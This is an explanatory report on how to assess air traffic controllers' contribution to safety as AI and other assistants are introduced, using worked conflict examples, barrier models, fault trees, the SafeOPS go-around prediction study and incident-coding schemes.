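# Assessing the Human Contribution to the Reliability of Air Traffic Control Alongside Automation

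## What controllers do, and what it means to contribute to reliability

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart, in the air and on the runway, while avoiding needless delay. Each licensed controller instructs the aircraft in one piece of airspace or at one airport. Pilots carry out the instructions, everyone follows procedures that set out much of their work in advance, and several layers of software raise an alarm when something goes wrong. *Human Performance in Air Traffic Management Safety* (2010), a white paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that Europe had no accident related to air traffic management in any of the five years to 2008. It credits controllers, pilots, engineers and other staff with keeping air travel extremely safe.

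That credit is plausible but hard to quantify. Accidents are too rare to give a reliable estimate, people and machines back each other up in ways that make their contributions hard to separate, and nobody can run busy airspace without controllers as a test. Measuring the contribution matters more now that providers are introducing assistants, meaning software (AI-based or not) that predicts, recommends or carries out parts of the controller's work. An assistant could make the whole system safer, or it could make it less safe even though each part looks fine when tested alone.

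### One conflict from start to finish

Providers divide airspace into sectors, which are blocks with a boundary on the map, a floor and a ceiling. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), based on observations of work in two UK operations rooms, describes two jobs at a sector. The controller instructs the aircraft, while the planner works out with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. Traffic differs enough between sectors that controllers must train and qualify on each one before working it.

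Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimums used in the basic en-route course for new UK controllers as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, either of which is enough. A conflict is a situation in which two aircraft will breach both minimums at the same time unless someone acts.

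This example uses callsigns from Carvell and colleagues and illustrative numbers. BAW123 is climbing to 34,000 feet, and AEU666 is already level at that altitude on a track that crosses BAW123's at right angles. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. BAW123 will reach the crossing point in ten minutes, when AEU666 will still be 2 miles, or 15 seconds, away from it. On perpendicular tracks at equal speeds, the closest approach is that remaining distance divided by √2, so the aircraft would pass about 1.4 miles apart. They would lose separation about 18 seconds before BAW123 reached the crossing point.

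The planner has the first chance to prevent this. Before AEU666 enters the sector, the planner and the neighbouring sector agree on a transfer point and a level, a process called coordination. A planner who spots the clash can ask for a different level so that the controller never has a conflict to solve. Suppose the planner accepts 34,000 feet.

The controller now has to find the problem. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) breaks this work into selective attention, perception, situation awareness, planning and action. The controller looks at the right part of the display, reads the two levels, projects both tracks forward until they meet, chooses a solution and gives the instruction. The stages often overlap, and an experienced controller may recognise the pair as a conflict at a glance.

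The remedy is a clearance, which authorises an aircraft to fly a particular level, heading or route. One option is to turn AEU666 so that it passes well behind BAW123, which by the same geometry means increasing its trailing distance from 2 miles to about 7.1. The other is to clear BAW123 only to 33,000 feet for now. Carvell and colleagues explain that instructors look for clearances that leave the aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. If the radio fails after a clearance to 33,000 feet, BAW123 levels off and passes underneath. If the controller instead clears it to 34,000 feet, planning to turn one of the aircraft five minutes later, safety depends on a second instruction that a single distraction could prevent.

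After giving a clearance, the controller must catch any mistake in the pilot's readback, which is hard because experts readily perceive what they expect. The controller must also remember to check that BAW123 did level off, and then to clear it to resume climbing in time to meet the level agreed with the next sector. The National Research Council calls this prospective memory and notes that controllers support it by marking up their flight strips, the paper or electronic records of each flight's clearances.

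### The automation already in place

The earliest automated warning comes from conflict prediction, which the industry calls medium-term conflict detection. The software uses flight plans, tracks and the clearances controllers have entered to project every flight forward, and it flags pairs that will come too close. FlightGlobal reported after trials at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome that it can do this up to 20 minutes ahead. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, lists 23 countries that use a version built for planners and controllers.

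Controllers still have to choose how to resolve a conflict and enter the correct data into the software. If the controller enters 33,000 feet but the pilot hears 34,000, the software predicts no conflict between BAW123 and AEU666. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers learn which unusual cases to check, compare one tool with another, and are trained never to rely solely on tools. A SESAR project's *Final Project Report* judged prediction no longer efficient in lower airspace, where many aircraft are climbing or descending, and proposed a separate controller tool that looks only 6 to 7 minutes ahead.

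Short-term conflict alert is a safety net that automatically warns of imminent danger after normal control has failed to prevent it. Santurbano told an aviation audience in *Keynote Presentation* that it is now standard equipment. The controller has very little time to notice the alert, judge whether it is real and issue an instruction.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The first conflict alert came when the two aircraft were about 1.6 miles apart, less than 30 seconds before impact, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026). *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) presents the human-performance findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. The alert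 looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, and it went off so often at this tower that investigators worried about controllers becoming desensitised. They also concluded that the controller should have issued a safety alert to the aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

Airborne collision avoidance works in the cockpit, independently of the controller, and issues advisories in two stages. Under the guidance for the jet's crew, as summarised by the NTSB (2026), pilots who receive a traffic advisory try to see the other aircraft and may not manoeuvre on the advisory alone. If they receive a resolution advisory, they must manoeuvre at once as the display indicates, even against the controller's instruction. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over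 Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the jet's system worked as designed, but the crew received no resolution advisory because the system suppresses them close to the ground.

Runway alerts do a similar job for aircraft and vehicles on the ground. On March 22, 2026, a landing Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. The truck had no transponder, the device that reports a vehicle's identity and position, so the tower's system could not track it reliably and gave no alert, according to AP's *Firefighter heard ‘stop, stop’ before LaGuardia jet crash*. Red runway entrance lights were still lit when the truck began to move. The last defence was the controller's radio call, but a firefighter in the truck heard "stop, stop, stop" without knowing who it was for. The controller was working two frequencies because of another emergency, according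 to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*.

### Alerting, recommending and acting

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that tools in operation identify conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take", which is too broad as a general statement. Since March 2024, controllers at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, have used a tool called LORD that displays the whole range of safe and unsafe actions open to them (TU Delft, 2024). Showing controllers which headings are safe settles a good part of the decision, though a strict reader could say that LORD suggests nothing because it does not pick an action. At Heathrow, a tool that went live in December 2024 calculates the minimum gap between each pair of arriving aircraft (Momberger Airport Information, 2024). *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt,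 2026) reports that the FAA's new AI tool in the United States, SMART, helps to identify more efficient routes in advance. Carvell and colleagues' larger point, that none of these tools takes the decision away from the controller, is better supported.

An assistant can alert the controller to a problem and leave the solution to the controller. It can recommend one or more solutions, which the controller accepts or rejects. Or it can act while the controller supervises and steps in when needed. One system may do all three. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned Maastricht system that would show the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out under certain conditions, such as night traffic. The system was not yet in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote.

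A finer scale, in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), has ten levels of automation for decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help with the decision, so a tool that only issues alerts belongs here. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, which is roughly what LORD does. At level 4 it suggests one alternative, at level 5 it carries that out if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without human involvement.

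For an assessment, the roles differ most in what happens when the assistant is wrong. If an alerting assistant misses the conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, the controller has to find it unaided. If a recommending assistant proposes a bad turn, it does harm only if the controller accepts it. With an acting assistant, the bad turn goes ahead unless the controller notices and intervenes. Catching that error depends on monitoring for rare, unexpected events, which the National Research Council lists among controllers' weaknesses, while it lists creative problem-solving among their strengths. The Council recommends limiting automation to lower levels when an action's outcome is uncertain. The outcome of handing a flight to the next sector is predictable, but the outcome of issuing a clearance is less so, because the pilot may be unable to follow it or may follow it wrongly.

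### Three questions about the controller

People who ask how reliable controllers are may want to know how often controllers err, how much risk they remove, or how much risk they introduce. The answers can differ widely.

In a hypothetical sector with 200,000 flight hours a year, 20,000 conflicts would end in a loss of separation if nobody acted. All figures here are illustrative. The controllers resolve all but 1 in 1,000 of these conflicts, which prevents 19,980 losses of separation and leaves 20. They also make 3,000 slips a year, such as a wrong level or a late call, and they, the planner or the pilots correct nearly all of them. The controllers' own instructions cause 5 more losses of separation, between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

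Error counts matter, and human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion, is a basic ingredient of any assessment. But an error that someone catches in time does little harm, and an error count leaves out the conflicts that controllers resolved. Used alone, it could suggest that the sector would be better off without them. At LaGuardia, the same controller helped to create the danger by clearing the truck to cross and, within seconds, tried to remove it by calling stop.

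Contribution combines the second and third questions. It is the difference between the risk with a person or tool doing its part and the risk without it, with everything else stated:

contribution = risk under the stated alternative − risk with the person or tool in place

A positive result means the person or tool makes the system safer. In the example, the risk with controllers is 20 + 5 = 25 losses of separation a year. The result depends heavily on what would replace them. Suppose the options are no replacement or one of two automatic systems, A and B, that resolve conflicts on their own in the same traffic.

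| Stated alternative (illustrative) | Losses of separation a year under it | Controllers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody resolves conflicts | 20,000 | 19,975 |
| Automatic system A | 110 | 85 |
| Automatic system B | 15 | −10 |

The controllers are the same in every row. The top row gives the figure most favorable to them but is probably the least useful, because no provider would run the same traffic with nobody in charge. People who claim that controllers prevent thousands of incidents, without naming the alternative, are usually assuming this one.

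A claim about a tool's contribution should also state what the tool is compared with and what stayed fixed. After the Washington collision, investigators simulated the helicopter with a collision avoidance system still under development. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that the risk of a near midair collision was more than 50% lower than for the same helicopter without the system, with no change to the altitudes at which the airliner's system stops issuing alerts. A SESAR trial called JARVIS compared AI advice with two alternatives. Eight experienced controllers worked with conflict detection only, with added advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with added advice based on expert judgement, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. If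 the AI's advice beat detection alone but only matched the expert rules, the trial would support giving controllers advice but provide little evidence for using AI to generate it. SESAR had not released results at the time.

A contribution is relative, so it doesn't show whether a system is safe enough. To judge that, authorities set a target level of safety, the highest accident rate they will accept from a given hazard. A common target for collisions in en-route airspace is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension (vertical, for instance), where a collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents. Suppose that 1 loss of separation in 100,000 ends in a collision, which is also an illustrative number. The sector's 25 losses a year would then amount to 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours, which meets the target. System A's 110 losses would amount to 11, more than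 twice the target, while system B would be well below it.

The National Research Council urges great caution with such absolute numbers and criticises their use as design targets in an earlier US modernisation programme. When a probability is very close to zero, the uncertainty tends to be large compared with the estimate. Analysts also leave out events they never imagined, such as when a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power to New York's approach control centre. Comparisons are somewhat more trustworthy, at least when the same doubtful assumption affects both sides. Even if the 1-in-100,000 figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the controllers would still beat system A, provided the figure applied equally to both.

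### Why an assistant changes what is being measured

Measuring the controller and the assistant once each and combining the results is not enough, because the assistant changes the controller's job. It changes which cases reach the controller. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, for example, plans to automate basic traffic fully and to support controllers in complex traffic, which would leave them the harder cases. The assistant also changes what the controller attends to, since a controller who is checking recommendations scans the display differently. Finally, it changes how much traffic the sector accepts. Santurbano credits short-term conflict alert with allowing more capacity as well as improving safety, and AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) expected the same of conflict prediction, because it moves work from the busy controller to the planner.

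A good controller can look bad just because the mix of cases changes. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 conflicts are easy and account for 2 of the 20 failures, while the other 5,000 are hard and account for 18. If an assistant takes over the easy ones, the controller's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.36% with no change in skill.

Growth in traffic can cancel a safety gain. The EUROCONTROL/FAA white paper states that "when traffic doubles, risk is squared", which presumably means that risk, like the number of pairs of aircraft that could meet, grows with the square of traffic. Suppose a different assistant halves the share of conflicts that the controller fails to resolve. At the old traffic level, losses of separation fall from 25 a year to 15. If the provider then accepts 40% more traffic, conflicts rise to 39,200, of which 19.6 go unresolved. The losses that the controller introduces rise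 in line with traffic from 5 to 7, bringing the total to 26.6, slightly more than the original 25. Per flight hour the sector is still safer, with 0.95 losses per 10,000 hours against 1.25. Whether this assistant raised or lowered risk therefore depends on the unit of risk and on whether the comparison holds traffic fixed, and an assessor has to state both before measuring anything.

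## Mapping the safety barriers and the controller's place in them

After settling the unit of risk and the comparison, an assessor has to find out where the controller acts in the chain of protection, because the same slip can be harmless early in that chain and fatal near its end. *D3.1 Risk framework* (Humm and Abate, 2021) takes its outline from the international standard on risk assessment, in which assessors identify risks, analyse them and then decide whether they are acceptable. Humm and Abate wrote it for SafeOPS, a European research project on an AI tool that warns tower controllers of go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away to try again.

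### From the proposed change to the accident types

An assessment starts by defining the change. *D3.2 Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) describes a label that appears beside an arriving aircraft on the radar display when it is about 4 to 6 nautical miles from the runway. The label disappears once the aircraft has landed or finished its go-around. The tool is an alerting assistant because it makes no recommendations.

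The assessor then describes the operation as it runs today. Humm and Abate put the go-around rate at 1 to 3 per 1,000 approaches. The crew is busy when a go-around begins, so its radio call may reach the controller several tens of seconds later, and an aircraft that has just taken off may be right ahead. Abate and Humm assumed busy traffic, with about 4 miles between most arrivals. A little extra warning matters less in light traffic, so this assumption makes an effect easier to find.

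Task analysis comes next. It splits a job into goals, the goals into tasks and the tasks into actions, until each piece is small enough to ask how it could fail. Abate and Humm arrived at four functions for the tower controller in a go-around:

- keep the runway to one user at a time
- keep aircraft separated
- keep lighter aircraft out of the turbulent wake of heavier ones
- avoid steering anyone towards high ground

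For separation alone, the controller has to check the distance, speed and wake category of nearby aircraft, choose an instruction, give it and hear the readback. They also have to agree on the plan with colleagues, update the flight strip, watch the climb and pass the aircraft to the next frequency.

The functions indicate which accident types to consider. SafeOPS chose five: collision on the runway, collision in the air on final approach, a wake encounter, running off the runway, and flying into terrain. Terrain was no real concern at the two participating airports, but the team kept it so that the results might apply to airports near mountains.

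The last step is to assign each task to a barrier, a function that stops a hazardous situation from getting worse. Abate and Humm insist that a go-around, which is easily mistaken for the hazard, is itself a barrier because it prevents worse outcomes, such as a collision with whatever is on the runway. An assistant that led to fewer go-arounds could therefore make landings more dangerous. Abate and Humm cite evidence that crews abandon only 5 to 10% of unstable approaches, and that the ones they continue carry a higher risk of running off the runway.

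### Precursors, barriers and gates

SafeOPS built on EUROCONTROL's Accident-Incident Model, a set of diagrams, one for each accident type. Each diagram shows a chain of hazardous situations, called precursors, leading to the accident, with a barrier between each precursor and the next. *Integrated Risk Modelling in ATM* (Kilner and Llobet Lopez, 2019) gives the chain for mid-air collisions.

| Precursor | Barrier that should stop it | What the barrier consists of |
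|---|---|---|
| Traffic hazards | Strategic planning | Design of routes and airspace |
| Strategic conflict | Demand and capacity balancing | Limits on how many flights enter a sector |
| Pre-tactical conflict | Planning | The planner's coordination |
| Tactical conflict | Tactical control | The controller's clearances |
| Imminent infringement | Short-term conflict alert | The alert and the controller's response |
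| Imminent collision | Airborne collision avoidance | The cockpit advisory and the crew's response |
| Near collision | Providence | Luck |

The Accident-Incident Model describes Europe as a whole. EUROCONTROL's IRiS models apply the same structure to individual providers. By 2019 they covered mid-air collisions, both en route and around airports, and collisions on runways and taxiways.

EUROCONTROL also publishes Safety Function Maps, which analysts use mainly to sort incidents. *SAFMAP MODELS* (Blajev, 2025) lists six barriers for en-route airspace. In the first three, air traffic control prevents conflicts from arising, stops conflicts from becoming losses of separation, and stops losses of separation from becoming collisions. The last three are the crew's collision avoidance system, the crew's eyesight and providence.

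In the earlier example of BAW123 and AEU666, the first barrier failed when the planner accepted AEU666 at 34,000 feet. The controller who levels BAW123 off at 33,000 feet is the second barrier. If separation is lost anyway, the third barrier is an urgent instruction from the same controller, who may still be working from the same mistaken picture of the traffic. Because several barriers can depend on one person, an assessor who treats them as independent will overstate the protection they provide.

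Blajev breaks each barrier into smaller functions and arranges them in one of two ways. Functions drawn side by side are all necessary. A pilot's response to an avoiding instruction, for example, fails if the pilot acts late or wrongly. Functions drawn one above another back each other up, so communication fails only if the normal radio frequency, the data link and the emergency frequency all fail. The functions are deliberately generic. Conflict prediction, a disciplined scan of the display or a colleague may perform the function "preventing the controller from overlooking an aircraft", so a new assistant is often another way to perform an existing function and adds no new barrier.

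Controllers can also create the conflicts that later barriers have to stop. Kilner and Llobet Lopez bring these into the chain through a side branch for conflicts induced on the ground, next to another for conflicts induced in the air. Blajev lists seven ways in which a clearance can cause one:

- poor coordination with another sector
- overlooking an aircraft
- confusing one aircraft with another
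- an unsafe plan
- a slip in carrying out a safe plan
- misjudging speeds or climb rates
- an unclear instruction

The pilot who questions a clearance that seems wrong is a further safeguard behind all seven. In *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, Blajev (2025) analysed 97 severe en-route incidents from 2024. In 50 of them, the controller had cleared one aircraft while overlooking another close by. A sample of severe incidents cannot give the rate at which controllers overlook aircraft, but without this branch the map would count every conflict controllers solve and leave out those they cause.

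Both kinds of map score barriers rather than individuals. If a trainee misses a conflict and the instructor proposes a solution that works, Blajev counts the planning function as a success. The same convention would record a success when an assistant rescues a controller. To know what either contributed, an analyst has to record separately who noticed the conflict and who solved it.

### A small fault tree

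A fault tree breaks the failure of a barrier into its causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together. For two causes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rules are:

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

AND: p₁ × p₂

A hypothetical airport, with illustrative figures throughout, has 100,000 approaches and 300 go-arounds a year, and every go-around has a departing aircraft just ahead. On 4% of go-arounds the controller sees the danger too late. On 1% the instruction is wrong, or the pilot misunderstands it. Either is enough for the controller's part to fail, so this is an OR gate, and the probability of failure is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or 4.96%. The aircraft then lose separation only if nobody else (a second controller or one of the crews) corrects the problem in time, which is assumed to be the case on 20% of those occasions. The AND gate gives 0.0496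 × 0.2, or about 1% of go-arounds, which is about 3 losses of separation a year.

Even a rough tree is useful for finding where an improvement would help most. Halving the late detections would bring the total down to 1.8 a year, while eliminating every faulty instruction would bring it down only to 2.4. An assistant that gives earlier warning therefore addresses the larger problem, provided the 4% and the 1% are about right. Estimating such numbers is a large task in itself.

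The multiplication is also valid only if the causes are independent, as Abate and Humm point out. If fog hides the danger from both controllers, the chance that nobody corrects the situation may rise from 20% to 60%, and the same tree then gives nearly 9 losses a year.

### What SafeOPS found, and from whom

Abate and Humm examined how a go-around prediction would affect the existing models. In the runway collision model, they added two causes of failure: a misleading prediction, and a prediction that leads to a wrong assessment of the situation. In the models for mid-air collision, wake and terrain, they added no causes but marked the existing ones that extra time might make less likely. They also drew a new model for an aircraft running off the runway after abandoning its take-off, which no existing model covered.

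They expected the main benefit to be more time. A controller who knows that an arrival will probably go around can hold the next departure on the ground, or tell the arriving crew in advance which way to turn. One controller thought this would be particularly useful when a heavy aircraft is waiting to depart ahead of a lighter arrival. Leaving enough room for a possible go-around every time would cause long delays, so controllers plan to give an immediate turn if one happens, which can mean a steep turn close to the ground. A reliable prediction would let them hold the departure in the few cases where a go-around is likely.

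The hazards mostly came from treating a forecast as a fact. A controller who expects a go-around might let a vehicle cross the runway, and then the aircraft lands. A controller who sees no label might stop preparing for a go-around. The label might also distract the controller from something more urgent. To avoid having two aircraft in the air, the controller might cancel a take-off already under way, and the departing aircraft might run off the end of the runway or overheat its brakes.

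The controllers SafeOPS consulted thought all of this very unlikely. They said they would not clear the vehicle because they learn never to base control on an assumption and never to clear a potential conflict. That is a good reason to think they would not do it on purpose, but a weaker reason to think it would not happen, since an error tree largely covers things people know they should not do. EUROCONTROL's *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities* for 2023 covers 16 severe runway incursions in which air traffic control caused the incorrect presence of a landing aircraft. In 6 of them, the controller did not detect the conflict and cleared the aircraft to land on an occupied runway.

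The expert evidence is also very thin. Four or five controllers (Abate and Humm give both numbers) discussed the models in two workshops. Two others filled in a questionnaire after seeing a report of the analysis they were meant to validate. None of the controllers had used the tool, which was too immature to try. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a significant amount"), the two respondents rated its potential to mislead them in managing the runway at 1 and 2, and its potential to distract them at 2 and 3. Both expected it to improve awareness of the traffic slightly.

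The two respondents disagreed about time, which was supposed to be the main benefit. Abate and Humm write that both expected a moderate increase in the time available for keeping aircraft separated, but in their appendix one of the two ticked "minor reduction". Elsewhere they acknowledge this controller's view that watching the predictions and planning around them also takes time, and call it slightly at odds with what the others thought, although this controller was one of only two respondents.

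The workshop controllers had agreed that the models covered every hazard, but the other respondent disagreed for three of the five functions. An early instruction about what to do "in case of go-around" might influence the pilot's decision whether to go around. A controller with predictions might also turn or stop departing aircraft more often than necessary, with some chance of a misunderstanding each time. The models included neither possibility. The exercise helps show which hazards to investigate, but it is poor evidence that they are small.

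SafeOPS then had controllers use a simple simulation that runs on a laptop. Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023) call it a first step towards assessing the tool's effect on operations. According to SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool*, correct predictions reduced both overall and peak workload, and they improved safety when they came before the controller had cleared the preceding departure for take-off. False predictions reduced capacity and increased workload. Abate and Humm had expected that a false prediction would not harm separation, because controllers would simply return to their original plan. The results were closer to the view of the questionnaire respondent who objected that a false alert "costs me time and capacity".

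The condition about take-off clearance limits the benefit considerably. Assuming an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft 4 to 6 miles out is about 100 to 155 seconds from the runway. By then the controller may already have cleared the departing aircraft for take-off, and controllers are very reluctant to stop an aircraft that has begun its take-off run.

A few simulated runs can provide little information about rare events, so Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024) moved to computer simulation in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling Enabled* to study how often a new procedure based on the predictions would lead to separation infringements and traffic alarms.

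### What a controller may infer from silence

Controllers told the SafeOPS team that they have no time to weigh a 60% chance of a go-around and would rather have fewer warnings they can treat as almost certain. The team therefore aimed for high precision, with a target of 90% of alerts turning out to be right. It accepted low recall, with the tool predicting only about 20% of all go-arounds. A year at the hypothetical airport would look like this.

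| Illustrative year | Aircraft goes around | Aircraft lands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| No alert | 240 | 99,693 | 99,933 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

An alert is strong evidence that a go-around is coming, raising its probability from 0.3% to 90%. The absence of an alert lowers the probability only to 0.24%, so a controller who sees no alert should prepare for a go-around exactly as before.

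Controllers would not learn this quickly from using the tool. If 20 controllers share the work equally, each sees three or four alerts a year and a false one about every three years. Abate and Humm expect trust to grow mainly from controllers' experience of the tool's accuracy, but at this rate a controller would need years to tell 90% precision from 70%. Each controller would also see about 5,000 approaches a year without an alert, and all but a dozen would end in a landing.

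In the fault tree, if a correct alert halves the chance that the controller sees the danger too late, from 4% to 2%, and nothing changes on the other 240 go-arounds, losses of separation fall from 2.98 a year to 2.74. But if controllers are slightly less ready when the tool gives no alert, so that their chance of seeing the danger too late on unannounced go-arounds rises from 4% to 4.5%, the whole benefit disappears. At 5%, the total is 3.2 a year, which is higher than without the tool. Because there are four unannounced go-arounds for every announced one, a loss of readiness only a quarter as large as the gain is enough to cancel it.

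All five controllers whom SafeOPS asked about this said they would always prepare for an unpredicted go-around. They probably meant it, and the project also planned guidelines forbidding the use of the tool to predict landings. But nobody can notice a change of half a percentage point in their own readiness, so interviews cannot show whether such a change would occur.

A better tool, with 80% recall and the same precision, would miss only 60 go-arounds a year, and the chance of a go-around when it gave no alert would fall to 0.06%. The benefit would be much larger, but controllers would also be much more tempted to treat the absence of an alert as assurance that the aircraft will land, a risk that Abate and Humm raise themselves.

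### Failures at the exchange between person and machine

SafeOPS found its hazards by asking where the tool touched existing accident models. A complementary approach starts from each point at which information passes between the person and the machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose doing this early in design, in five steps:

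1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where one passes information to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each point.
4. Reword each failure for the system in question.
5. Trace its causes upstream and its effects downstream.

Their list covers both the machine's output and the person's use of it in each exchange. For the output, the analyst asks how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input gives the same answer, and whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot. The analyst also asks how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and how it behaves at the edge of the conditions it was built for. For the person, the analyst asks whether they use the output as the designer intended, with misuse and disuse as the two main departures.

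Larwood and colleagues use an invented air traffic system as their worked example. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and an AI recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. Larwood and colleagues examine the moment when the recommendation reaches the controller and find that it may keep changing, be incomprehensible, or take too long to understand. These problems may come from data outside the AI's normal range or from an algorithm that overreacts to small changes. After several baffling recommendations, a controller may stop reading them (disuse) or accept them without understanding them (misuse).

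So a single fault in the machine can produce opposite faults in the controller, and the remedies differ. A steadier sequence deals with the cause. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance, which would reveal both the controller who always agrees and the one who never does. But the method is only a disciplined way of asking questions. It gives no probabilities, and an invented example cannot show that it finds hazards other methods miss.

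Applied to the go-around tool, the same search produces a list like this one.

| Failure at the exchange | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The label appears after the take-off clearance | The controller gains little and has one more thing to read |
| Wrong | The aircraft lands after all | A needless delay or, at worst, a vehicle on the runway |
| Not understood | The controller takes "probably" to mean "certainly" | A clearance that is safe only if the prediction is right |
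| Ignored | After a false alert, the controller discounts the next one | A correct warning brings no benefit |
| Silent | The aircraft goes around without a label | A slower response, if the controller had relied on the silence |

Each row then needs a place in the fault tree, or a stated reason for leaving it out.

### Whether safety nets count towards the target

Mapping the barriers does not settle how many of them an assessor may count when comparing the risk with the target level of safety. EUROCONTROL's accident models include short-term conflict alert and airborne collision avoidance like any other barrier. EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission, which set safety requirements for European air traffic control in the early 2000s, took the stricter view that providers should meet the target without counting such safety nets.

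Whether the assessment counts the cockpit systems can determine whether a sector meets the target. The hypothetical en-route sector had 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours, half the target, if 1 loss of separation in 100,000 ends in a collision. That ratio implicitly included the effect of the cockpit systems. If they prevent nine collisions out of ten (again an illustrative figure), 1 loss of separation in 10,000 would end in a collision without them. The same sector would then have 25 accidents per billion flight hours, five times the target.

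The case for leaving safety nets out is mainly about incentives. Safety nets exist to catch failures that nobody foresaw, and a provider that counts on them in advance can use that margin to justify more traffic or weaker control. They are also unavailable in some of the cases where they are most needed. In EUROCONTROL's 2023 sample of severe incidents near airports, airborne collision avoidance was unavailable in all 11 incidents that it failed to stop, often because one of the aircraft had no transponder, which a ground provider has little control over.

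Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, treats short-term conflict alert as part of how controllers keep aircraft apart. He proposes counting all actual breaches of separation, and then the incidents that the ground side, including the alert, failed to resolve. The ratio of the second count to the first measures how well the ground side copes. Multiplying the second count by the share of those incidents that cockpit systems also fail to resolve gives an indication of the collision rate.

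Including the alert in the risk figure has the great advantage of describing the system that exists. Controllers work with the alert switched on, so nobody can observe how they would perform without it, and a figure that leaves it out is partly guesswork. Including it also reflects the risk passengers face, which is the risk that remains with every barrier in place.

Brooker also argues that the scaling factor would not depend strongly on a country's airspace or ground control, so countries could be compared fairly. Later incident records give some reason to doubt this. Blajev reports that of the 18 severe en-route incidents in 2024 that airborne collision avoidance did not stop, 17 involved aircraft entering restricted airspace. A country with more military areas, or more drones near its airports, could have a considerably worse factor than its neighbours.

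Brooker's approach is better for measuring a contribution, because leaving out a working barrier distorts the risk on both sides of the comparison. The regulators' worry about incentives is still hard to dismiss when deciding whether control is good enough, and an assessor can address it by giving the risk both with and without safety nets. Suppose a new assistant arrives together with a better cockpit system. Losses of separation rise from 25 a year to 40, while the share that end in a collision halves. With safety nets counted, the risk falls from 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours to 2. Without them, it rises from 25 to 40. Only the second figure shows that the controller and the assistant are doing worse together than the controller did alone.

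## What incident records and observation show about controllers

Records of past incidents are the most plentiful evidence for filling in a map of barriers. Authorities have investigated thousands of incidents, and researchers have spent decades working out how to classify the controller errors in them. These records show a good deal about how controllers fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliable controllers are, because almost nobody records the conflicts that controllers resolve without incident.

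### Coding one error

*Development of an FAA-EUROCONTROL Technique for the Analysis of Human Error* (Pounds and Isaac, 2002) compared two coding schemes, HERA and HFACS, and proposed merging them. Analysts using HERA, EUROCONTROL's scheme, read an incident account from the beginning, mark each controller error, and take each one through a series of flowcharts. HFACS comes from US Navy accident investigation. Its analysts start from the last unsafe act and work backwards to the person's condition, the supervision and the organisation. The merged technique, JANUS, keeps HERA's detail about mental processes and adds HFACS's coverage of supervisors and management. TRACEr, a technique from UK air traffic control, uses layers much like HERA's, and analysts can also use it to predict errors in a system that is still being designed.

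In one incident that Pounds and Isaac used, an arriving aircraft descended to an altitude that put it in conflict with another aircraft passing over. The first error was that the controller missed an incorrect readback of the altitude. HERA's analysts coded it as follows.

| Step | What the analyst asks | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What was the controller doing? | Radio communication, readback |
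| Information | What was it about? | Descent, clearance, altitude |
| External error mode | What was the visible result? | Incorrect information received or recorded |
| Cognitive domain | Which mental process failed? | Perception and vigilance |
| Internal error mode | How did it fail? | The controller did not detect the error by ear |
| Psychological mechanism | Why did it fail? | Expectation bias |
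| Performance shaping factor | What made it more likely? | The pilot did not follow radio standards |

HFACS classifies the same error only as a skill-based error caused by a failure of attention. The longer code is more useful for finding a remedy, because a controller who heard what they expected to hear needs different help from one who was busy with something else.

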